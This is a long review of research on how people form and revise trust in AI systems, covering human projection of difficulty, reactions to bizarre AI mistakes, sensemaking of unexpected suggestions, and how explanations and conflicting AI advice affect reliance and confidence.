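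*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites a survey of 240 firms. Many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. The paper also cites experiments in which people gave experts' forecasts more weight than algorithms'. These studies show a preference for people over algorithms, but they don't show that seeing mistakes caused it.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people in judge-advisor experiments gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, even when forecasting how popular a song would be. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

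The two findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without seeing the algorithm make mistakes. People may start with a high opinion of an algorithm and quickly lose it once they see a mistake. The findings leave open which mistakes lower that opinion most.

### From one answer to general ability

The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI system as they would a person taking a test. In their "ability model", each test-taker has a single level of ability and each question a single level of difficulty. More able test-takers do better on every question, and everyone does worse on harder ones. The model also requires that, to an observer, success on a hard question is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy question is stronger evidence of low ability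 than failure on a hard one.

Suppose a strong solver gets 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak solver gets 80% and 20%. An observer sees one answer from a solver they think is equally likely to be strong or weak.

| What the observer sees | Chance that the solver is strong (was 0.50) | Expected success on another hard question (was 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy question | 0.09 | 0.25 |
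| Fails a hard question | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Passes an easy question | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Passes a hard question | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Failing an easy problem damages trust the most because a strong solver does so only 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a weak one. This reasoning is sound when applied to people, since designers of school tests use models with these properties.

Trouble starts when the observer uses human difficulty to judge a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection and write it as

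perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the observer judges the system by its own pattern of strengths, and at 1 they assume that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the system. The same idea applies to similarity: an observer may assume that two questions that look alike to people look alike to the AI.

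### What people expected ChatGPT to find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It failed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a question didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

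In a study by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants expected ChatGPT to answer about 90% of the easiest questions correctly and 65% of the hardest. Others, who made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, expected 85% and 30%. Expected accuracy therefore fell about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, but this was partly because participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. When Dreyfuss and Raux included only the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, the two drops were almost the same. Participants gave ChatGPT exactly a 100% chance of answering correctly in 43% of their predictions, compared with 14% for a person, which fits the idea that people expect near-perfection from machines.

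Next, each participant estimated the chance that ChatGPT would answer a hard question correctly, saw it pass or fail a different question, and estimated again. The researchers included a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer because some of its mistakes were hard to believe. As the ability model predicts, estimates fell most after ChatGPT failed an easy question and rose most after it answered a hard one correctly.

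The effect was weaker for failures than for successes. Based on Dreyfuss and Raux's regression estimates and the questions they chose, a failure on an easy question lowered belief by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A success on a hard question raised belief by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. They suggest this is partly because people also compare questions directly. The question participants had to predict was always hard, so it resembled the hard question in a success but not the easy question in a failure.

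Other systems of the time gave different results on the same questions. GPT-4 got so few wrong that its success rate could vary little with difficulty. Google's Bard did clearly worse on questions people found hard. Its success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each additional percentage point of people who got a question wrong. Participants had expected ChatGPT's success rate to fall at almost the same rate, so someone who used human difficulty to judge Bard would have been roughly right about how much worse it did on harder questions.

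### All or nothing

The ability model treats ability as a single scale, so an AI system that beats people at hard questions must also beat them at easy ones. Someone who believes this will give the system all of the work or none of it, even when splitting the work would be best. Giving it none is an especially hard mistake to correct, because a person who never uses the system sees no results that could change their mind. In Dreyfuss and Raux's extension of the model to a technology that improves over time, projection first delays adoption and then leads people to hand over too much work.

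They tested the prediction in an experiment with two sets of questions. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% right on both. Participants assigned 60 questions one at a time to a person or the AI, saw each result, and earned three cents for every correct answer. They then chose who would answer ten more questions from each set.

Half the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box", with instructions that avoided any wording that suggested a human. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both sets, compared with 15% in the black box group. The best split was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group.

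These figures come from 117 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but its participants did not choose the best split more often. Dreyfuss and Raux found that many of those participants had misjudged which set people found harder, so the researchers told the second sample that one set was at "grade school" level and the other at "high school" level. This misjudgment is a reasonable explanation for the lack of improvement in the first sample, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. The drop in over-adoption is therefore better supported than the improvement in decisions.

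A human-like presentation also made people more optimistic from the start, which could lead to over-adoption even without projection. The difference of about 20 percentage points remained after Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for those initial expectations. But over-adoption lowered scores only slightly here. On the final 20 questions, the best split between the AI and people would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI and 10.1 from giving everything to people. Participants who used Morgan for everything therefore had little reason to look for a better plan.

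### A parenting chatbot's strange answers

In the mathematics experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux paid people to make predictions about an AI system they had no particular need for. The researchers also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting site ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its advice is sound in itself. But it sometimes answers a different question from the one the parent asked.

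Some of these misunderstandings are stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were, and another estimated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in that way.

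They then showed five conversations to 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying to have one. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half the participants saw the more reasonable mistakes and half saw the less reasonable ones. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further in the group that saw the less reasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% further. At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% in the other group.

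The effect on later use is less certain. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and about 6 in the second (1.3%) asked Dewey a question.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents drew too much from the strange answers, since users rate most of Dewey's answers as highly useful. Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their opinions could not both be accurate. But the parents did not know how Dewey worked, and two of the five answers they saw were useless. If chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food are usually worse than chatbots that confuse brands with installation, the parents' larger drop in trust was reasonable given what they knew. The experiment didn't compare chatbots, so we can't tell from it whether this is true. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. They write that it could be entirely rational for a user with little information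 to start from how a person would perform. This lets people learn from a few answers, but they learn the wrong thing when the system's strengths differ from a person's.

### From one question to the next

A single scale of ability can't fully explain how people judge an AI system, because they don't treat every answer as relevant to every task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, no participant changed their estimate. For example, a correct answer about a television sitcom didn't affect how well people expected the model to do arithmetic. Dreyfuss and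 Raux suggest that people see some abilities, such as mathematics and physics, as more closely connected than others.

Vafa and colleagues looked for the pairs that did matter by training a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. The predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to strengthen people's belief that an AI system could handle complex chemistry, but a wrong answer would often weaken it. The ability model predicts this pattern for easy questions.

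Such generalisations can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who learns the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. If the same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, they may assume it can do all mathematics. If they then give it equal amounts of all three kinds of problem, it will fail a third of the time.

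Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in the models of the day. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched what the models could do. GPT-4 came first when a wrong answer counted no more than a missed opportunity, and last when mistakes were penalised heavily. Its score in the second case was 0.379, only slightly below the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much weaker model. The scores also relied on the trained model's predictions of people's beliefs. But the failures were easy to recognise. Llama-2 tracked players' positions correctly in one football puzzle and failed on another with almost the same wording.

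People also carry expectations between tasks when they use one system for many things. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The system had a fixed accuracy on each task. For every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. A user who doesn't know how the system's abilities are connected has some reason to carry over part of an opinion, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in expecting a rational user to start afresh.

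Within each task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. Suppose someone's opinion of a system is equivalent to having seen it succeed 8 times in 10. One failure should lower their estimate from 80% to 73%, but a revision half that size would lower it only to about 76%. This can be consistent with algorithm aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues compared people's reactions to an algorithm with their reactions to a person. People could underreact to both, relative to Bayes' rule, and still react more strongly to the algorithm.

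Bad impressions can also spread from one system to others. Biswas and colleagues describe a "one bad apple" experiment in which people who had seen one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In another experiment they describe, people who saw one AI system behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than people who saw a human do the same.

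### How often current models fail easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models much newer than ChatGPT 3.5 on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd in such a capable system, so the test collects the kind of strange mistakes discussed here.

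On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Individual people, working without tools, got 91% right on the part of the test they took. Kelly and colleagues also arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and counted a group as solved only if a model answered all four correctly on four tries each. The top five models solved 86% of the groups on average, and the weakest of the 18 models solved 19%.

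*HumanVQA* (2026) reports on 518 questions about images that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Of these, 261 were answered correctly by all eleven strong models in the comparison, so at least one model got about half of the questions wrong. Only two questions were answered wrongly by nine or more models. These figures probably overstate how often users meet such failures, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test.

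The questions people find hard are still a poor guide to the ones models find hard. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the tasks where the models were least accurate. The human and model scores came from different sets of questions, all written to make models fail, so the exact correlation may not hold elsewhere. Still, the mismatch that Dreyfuss and Raux relied on persists in newer models than the one they tested.

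### When a bizarre mistake is good evidence

A mistake is evidence of low ability to the extent that weak systems make it more often than strong ones. The same kind of comparison decided trust in the source model. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, failed 2.2% of single tries, and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed 31.3%. If a user knows they are talking to one of these two models but not which, a failure on a typical question from the test makes the odds that it is the weaker one about 14 times higher. A correct answer makes the odds that it is the stronger one only 1.4 times higher. So the ability model is right here, and a failure on an easy question deserves far more attention than a success on one.

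The inference fails when models are closer in ability. Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon failed slightly more often than Gemini 4 Neon, a model from a lower tier, although the difference was within the margin of error. Some questions are also too hard for nearly every model. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, but few failed on the other three. A user who asks that variant learns almost nothing about how their model compares with others.

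A mistake may also be weak evidence about the system's next answer. When one of the top 12 models failed on any variant in a group of four, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three on every try. A chatbot that miscounts the chairs in one photograph may well count them correctly in the next.

The miscount also gives little reason to doubt the AI's answer about the tax treaty. About 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test came from errors of visual perception. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, the share of groups it solved reliably fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. This suggests that visual errors and reasoning errors have largely separate causes. A company that wants an AI system to read gauges from photographs should take the miscounted chairs much more seriously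 than someone with a question about tax should.

Some bizarre mistakes are more worrying than they look. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. The same error could affect its answers about a contract that looks standard except for one clause, or a patient with a common set of symptoms and one that doesn't fit. A user who dismisses the mistake because nobody needs help with riddles would be ignoring good evidence about how the model might handle work that matters to them.

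## How people try to make sense of an unexpected suggestion

A person who gets an odd answer from an AI system often can't tell whether it is a mistake or reflects something they missed. They have to work out how anyone could have arrived at that answer, a process that organisational researchers call sensemaking. The idea comes mostly from Karl Weick, who studied how people in organisations explain events that confuse them.

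In this theory, people interpret a task through a frame, which often consists of "if-then" rules. A mechanic may assume that if a car won't start on a frosty morning, then its battery is flat. Rules like this save time, because nobody can consider every detail of a situation, but they also affect which details a person notices. If a diagnostic app blames the fuel pump, the mechanic may ignore the suggestion, look for a way a bad pump could fit the signs, or replace the battery theory with the app's.

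The theory predicts that people usually protect their frame until it fails them unexpectedly. They then search for anything that might explain the failure, including information they would otherwise have overlooked. *Sensemaking and AI* (Di Prisco and Dello Russo, 2026) gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. An instrument called the flight director misled the pilots with wrong indications, even though they had been trained to disregard it when speed readings were unreliable.

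### Four responses

A person can accept or refuse an unexpected suggestion, and can do either with or without trying to understand it.

| | Tries to understand the suggestion | Does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts it** | Engaged acceptance | Unengaged acceptance |
| **Refuses it** | Engaged refusal | Unengaged refusal |

In research on doctors who used AI for diagnosis, Lebovitz and colleagues distinguished between engaged and unengaged responses to the AI's suggestions. Engaging with a suggestion takes time, which reduces the savings organisations hope for when they buy an AI system. Accepting suggestions without engaging with them exposes organisations to the system's worst mistakes, and if staff reject them without engaging, the organisation has paid for advice nobody considers.

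Engaging with a suggestion doesn't always lead to a better decision. People may study a good suggestion for an hour and still reject it, and they lose nothing by dismissing nonsense at a glance. Researchers therefore have to assess whether a decision was right separately from how people reached it.

### A puzzle with a false "wrong"

Di Prisco and Dello Russo studied what leads people to one response rather than another. In their first experiment, participants solved four puzzles online by filling in the missing numbers in a sequence and explaining the rule. The first two puzzles had easy solutions in which the numbers always rose, and everyone learned that they had solved them. This gave participants a frame for the rest of the task.

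The same approach worked on the third puzzle. But the researchers told half the participants that their answer was wrong, whatever they had written, and the other half that it was right. This feedback made only the first group doubt their frame.

The fourth puzzle was 4, 12, _, 28, _. Someone who expects rising numbers can add 8 each time and answer 20 and 36. About half of the participants could click a button to see an AI's suggestion, which was 40 and 36. The researchers had chosen it to break the pattern, because 40 comes before 28. The suggestion still follows a rule of sorts, since 12 + 28 and 4 + 36 both equal 40, but nobody who worked without it found that solution.

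Participants read that the AI had been right 70% of the time in earlier tests. They could earn a bonus of up to $0.89 on this puzzle, but the researchers said they would halve it for a correct answer without an explanation. Anyone who copied the suggestion without understanding it therefore expected to lose half the bonus even if the answer was correct.

### What an intact or shaken frame changed

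The analysis covers 93 people who saw the suggestion. The odds ratios and totals that di Prisco and Dello Russo report imply the following counts.

| Response to the suggestion | Intact frame (41 people) | Shaken frame (52 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Unengaged refusal | 22 (54%) | 9 (17%) |
| Engaged refusal | 12 (29%) | 23 (44%) |
| Unengaged acceptance | 6 (15%) | 18 (35%) |
| Engaged acceptance | 1 (2%) | 2 (4%) |

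When the frame was intact, 22 of 41 people refused the suggestion without trying to understand it, compared with 9 of 52 when the frame was shaken. The odds of refusing in this way were therefore about 5.5 times higher with an intact frame. When the frame was shaken, 38% of people accepted the suggestion, compared with 17% when it was intact, so the odds of accepting were about 3 times higher with a shaken frame.

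Both differences are statistically significant, but the sample is too small to estimate their size precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 2.2 to 14.2 for refusal and 1.1 to 8.1 for acceptance. Most people with a shaken frame still refused the suggestion, although many studied it first. Only 3 of the 27 people who accepted the suggestion could explain it.

The analysis also leaves out 39 people who had the button but never clicked it. Never looking at a suggestion is the clearest form of unengaged refusal. Including these people would put just over half of everyone with access to the AI in that category. It could also make the effect of the false feedback larger or smaller, depending on which group they came from.

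Participants who saw the suggestion took an average of 110 seconds on the puzzle, compared with 69 seconds for those who did not. False negative feedback added about as much time. Di Prisco and Dello Russo had expected the suggestion to slow people down more if their frame was shaken, but found no evidence of this.

### Explaining the AI's answer instead of solving the puzzle

To find out how people spent the extra time, di Prisco and Dello Russo repeated the task with 50 management students who thought aloud during a video call. This time the suggestion appeared automatically. Two coders labelled each stretch of speech by what the student was doing, such as searching for their own solution or trying to explain the AI's.

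Students with a shaken frame spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the AI's answer, compared with 41 seconds for students with an intact frame. The groups didn't differ reliably in the time they spent on anything else. Seven of the 25 students with a shaken frame accepted the suggestion, as did four of the 25 with an intact frame, but chance could easily produce that gap.

Of the 11 people who accepted the AI's answer, 7 never looked for a solution of their own. They spent all their remaining time trying to justify the AI's answer, and 5 of them accepted it without finding a reason. One said they became "obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution". Di Prisco and Dello Russo use the term "problematization pivoting" for switching from solving the problem to explaining the AI's answer, assuming it must be correct.

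The recordings are good evidence that this happens, but weaker evidence that it causes acceptance, because a student who never looks for another answer has only the AI's to submit. Another 27 students refused the suggestion after trying to explain it. Of these, 23 found no explanation and decided that the AI had malfunctioned. The other 4 found one but preferred their own solution because it was simpler and fitted the earlier puzzles.

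Students who tried and failed to explain the suggestion were labelled engaged if they then refused it, but unengaged if they accepted it. Five of the six "unengaged" accepters had searched for an explanation without finding one, so it would be misleading to say that they followed the AI without thinking. The first experiment used the same rule for acceptance, so some of its 18 unengaged accepters with a shaken frame may also have searched for an explanation.

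### Absurd suggestions

In a third experiment, di Prisco and Dello Russo told all 163 participants that their third answer was wrong, then varied the suggestion for the fourth puzzle. An answer counted as correct if it fitted some possible pattern.

| Suggestion | Does it fit a rule? | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.7% | 75 seconds |
| 16 and 44 | Yes, and the numbers rise: each is the sum of the previous two | 90% | 88 seconds |
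| 40 and 36 | Yes, but the numbers rise and then fall | 100% | 107 seconds |
| 48 and 36 | No | 65% | 118 seconds |

The absurd suggestion clearly did harm. With about 40 people in each group, roughly 14 gave a wrong answer after seeing it, compared with 4 in the group that saw no suggestion. The suggestion of 40 and 36 went against people's expectations just as much, but it did no harm because it was a valid solution.

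*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary of the research by IESEG, di Prisco's business school, reports that blind reliance is "even stronger" when an AI's output is clearly wrong or absurd. The experiment supports this only weakly. The odds of unengaged acceptance were three times as high for the absurd suggestion as for the suggestions of 16 and 44, but the confidence interval, from 0.95 to 9.5, includes 1, which would mean no difference. The result became significant only when the researchers added control variables such as personality and trust in AI. A test across all three suggestions, without those controls, found no significant effect.

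We should also expect more unengaged acceptance of an absurd suggestion for a simpler reason. No rule explains 48, so everyone who accepted it counted as unengaged, while people who accepted 16 and 44 could often explain their choice and counted as engaged. The estimated odds of accepting the suggestion at all were about half as high for the absurd one, though this difference wasn't significant either. The results therefore don't show that absurdity makes a suggestion more persuasive.

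### Was it unreasonable to follow the AI?

Participants with a shaken frame believed they had just learned that their method didn't work, which gave them a good reason to rely more on someone else.

Suppose that a participant thinks either their own answer or the AI's is right, but not both. They are 90% sure of their method and know that the AI is right 70% of the time. The chance that the AI is right about this puzzle is then

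(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

so they should keep their own answer. If the bad news about the third puzzle cuts their confidence in their method to 50%, the same calculation gives the AI a 70% chance. A correct answer they can't explain earns half the bonus, so accepting the suggestion is worth 0.35 of the bonus on average, and their own answer is worth 0.30. At that point even "blind" acceptance pays slightly better. The break-even point is about 54% confidence in their own method.

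*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar link between confidence and rejecting AI suggestions. Each extra point of confidence before participants saw the AI's answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an answer that conflicted with their own. People who refused a suggestion without engaging with it, while their understanding of the task was intact, also fit this pattern, since they had reason to be confident after solving all three puzzles.

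Reasonable updating can't justify everything the accepters did, though. When one rule fails, a person should look for others, but the students who only tried to justify the AI's answer stopped looking. Someone who spends two minutes looking for a rule that gives 48 and finds none should also trust the suggestion less than they did at the start.

Their results lead Di Prisco and Dello Russo to warn that people may follow an AI most readily when it is most likely to be wrong, because frames tend to fail in rare situations and AI systems may have been trained on few examples of those. This is plausible, but the experiments couldn't test it, because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves. A person's frame can also fail because they are inexperienced. A rash that appears thousands of times in a system's training data may baffle a new parent, who would then be right to lean on the system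 more.

It is also unclear how well results from number puzzles apply to decisions about hiring or investment. Di Prisco and Dello Russo suspect that people at work would accept unexpected suggestions more often than their participants did, because ambiguous problems make it easier to reconcile a suggestion with existing beliefs.

### When people want an explanation

In all three experiments, the suggestion came without reasons. Many AI systems can give reasons, and people seem to want them most when an output is unexpected. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science work, cites research in which people tended to ask about events they considered abnormal or unexpected. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) cites a similar conclusion about AI, that non-experts most often need an explanation of a particular output because it surprised them.

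In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) showed people scenarios in which software sorted texts into categories. When the software's choice matched their expectations, most people wanted no explanation. When it didn't, people differed in what kind of explanation they wanted. Those who answered in their own words slightly favoured a description of how the software's internal workings had led to the result.

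*Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) reports that earlier work by Riveiro and Thill did not support the idea that counterfactual explanations might be best when people expected a different output. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to give the output the person expected.

The wish for an explanation may also show whom a person already suspects of being wrong. In *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues discussed designs for AI tools with 32 people who had no technical training. One participant said that if an AI valued a house differently from them and reported high certainty, they would want to know why their own estimate was wrong. Like the students who tried to justify the puzzle answer, this participant would be looking for reasons to agree. The opposite may have been true in the experiments in *A Psychological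 Theory of Explainability* (2022), where people expected the AI to be mostly right and found its explanations more helpful when it was wrong.

### Surprise as difficulty of explaining

*Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do* (Foster and Keane, 2013) proposes that the harder people find an outcome to explain, the more it surprises them. Shannon surprise, by contrast, depends only on how improbable the outcome was.

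In one study, 40 students read short stories with surprising endings. In one story, a woman goes for a swim at the beach, dries herself off and notices that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. Only the red skin has a ready explanation. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated endings with a ready explanation 3.92 for surprise and endings without one 5.73. Turquoise skin is also much less common than red skin, so this result alone can't show whether an ending is more surprising because it is harder to explain or because it is less likely.

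The two are easier to tell apart in another part of the experiment. Before rating how surprising each ending was, some students wrote down the first explanation they could think of, while others answered simple questions about the story. For the same endings, the students who wrote an explanation gave an average rating of 4.40, compared with 5.27 for the others. Explaining an ending also made it less surprising in a second experiment with 60 students.

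The students' explanations didn't have to be true. If the same happens with AI outputs, a plausible story could make a strange answer feel ordinary without giving the user any evidence that it's correct. A user might stop checking after inventing a rule to explain an absurd number, or after reading a fluent justification from the system.

### Explanations and wrong answers

Explanations are most useful when they help people accept an AI's correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. In several experiments, they persuaded people about equally whether the AI was right or wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

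In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system. Explanations made participants more accurate but also more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct. The researchers cite earlier work in which explanations increased acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice, and a meta-analysis which found that AI advice improved performance but explanations added no further improvement.

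Explanations can raise people's accuracy without making them better at spotting errors. Suppose an AI is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and an explanation makes people 4 percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They will accept 3 more correct answers and 1 more incorrect one, a net gain of 2 correct decisions. If the AI were right in only 25 of 100, the same explanation would lead to 2 fewer correct decisions. An experimenter who measured only accuracy could conclude that the explanation helped people think, when it only made them more likely to follow an AI that was usually right.

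Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI had concluded from each of its two sources, photographs and a list of the car's specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, but their decisions didn't change when the conclusions conflicted. The researchers had made the AI right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement made participants more compliant even though it was no sign of accuracy. Participants had no way to know this, and treating agreement as a good sign is often sensible.

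Explanations don't always persuade people to accept an AI's recommendations. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who plan nurses' shifts looked at the explanations and valued them, but did not accept significantly more recommendations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants' accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done much better by always following it.

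People may get little help from explanations because they miss the faults in them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read an AI's verdict on a moral scenario and its step-by-step reasoning. For some readers, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, readers noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of that 39% was probably false alarms.

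Readers who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Their trust was closely tied to whether they agreed with the verdict. Readers who disagreed with it were somewhat more likely to report an error, which suggests that an unexpected verdict may prompt people to read more carefully. But finding an error could also have led readers to disagree, since it gave them less reason to accept the verdict.

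Missing steps matter most in practice. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six AI models and found that missing steps were the most common fault. They also asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error. A user who only wants to know why a chatbot gave a strange answer isn't asked to look for errors, and may well notice fewer of them.

### Familiar reasons for an unexpected recommendation

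An explanation can also show people that an unexpected recommendation follows from something they care about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers.

One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation. For a participant who valued caring for others more than achievement, the replies were:

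- Go, because being there shows that you care. This adviser shared both the participant's decision and their reasons.
- Go, because it will strengthen your reputation. This adviser shared only the decision.
- Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself. This adviser shared only the reasons.

When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that matched their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. So people don't always prefer an AI system that tells them what they expect to hear.

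In these comparisons, participants' choice of adviser seemed to depend more on the recommendation than on the reasons for it. The party-goer's first two advisers made the same recommendation for different reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. The two advisers that argued from the participant's own values differed only in their recommendation, and participants preferred the one that recommended the opposite of what they were likely to do. They may have wanted a case against their likely decision that they could take seriously, but they might have liked any opposing view. Testing this would have required a fourth adviser that recommended the opposite for reasons the participant didn't share.

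The researchers also inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values friendship more than achievement may still want to stay at home before an important presentation, in which case the adviser meant to disagree with them would have agreed.

People may want to hear an opposing case without acting on it. Familiar reasons can also persuade people to accept an arbitrary recommendation, as they did in the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

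The preference for an opposing recommendation also disappeared when participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what each would recommend. They declined all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who should draft a message for them, and 38% of choices about who should act on their behalf. The drafting tasks were different, but the consulting and acting choices involved the same six situations, so participants were clearly less willing to let an AI act for them than to hear its advice.

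## What AI advice does to confidence, doubt and independent judgement

Someone who considers an AI system's answer and rejects it has the same weight of advice, zero, as someone who never read it. But the person who considered it may be less sure of their own answer. Some researchers therefore record people's confidence as well as their answers. Others have studied whether people who can ask an AI system still admit that they don't know something, and whether they can tell how much of a decision came from the AI.

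### Keeping an answer while doubting it

Suppose someone is 80% sure that a contract lets them cancel early. They ask a chatbot that, in their view, gets such questions right 70% of the time, and it disagrees. If the chatbot's mistakes have nothing to do with theirs, the chance that they are right becomes

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

They should keep their answer but be less confident in it. Someone who started out only 60% sure should switch, because the same calculation gives their original answer a 39% chance of being right. They would then be 61% sure of the new answer, about as sure as they were of the old one. So even among people who update perfectly, confidence can fall most in those who reject the advice.

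*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. After a short conversation, each participant decided how much money to give another player. They then predicted how much the other player had given them, rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from AI, and made a final prediction. Confidence fell after participants saw the estimate, and it fell further among those who rejected it.

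The researchers set the estimate themselves, without an algorithm, and always placed it above or below the participant's own prediction. It therefore contained no information about the other player. Participants didn't know this, so it was reasonable for them to feel some doubt.

The advice may not have caused the drop. Every participant saw advice, so people might have become less sure just because they answered twice. Those who rejected the advice may also have started out more confident, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people give a second rating, which could explain part of their larger drop.

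Soleimanof and Neufeld also measured how well each person's confidence matched their accuracy. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The gap was smaller among participants whose confidence matched poorly. Taking advice when you feel unsure is sensible if your doubts tend to be justified.

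Many people are instead too sure of themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. For such people, losing some confidence when an AI contradicts them could be an improvement.

### When people blame the AI for disagreeing

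A University of Michigan study of 482 people, led by Atamer and Pinto (2026), found that participants became more confident when an AI system agreed with them about a personal dilemma. When it disagreed, they mainly lowered their opinion of the AI.

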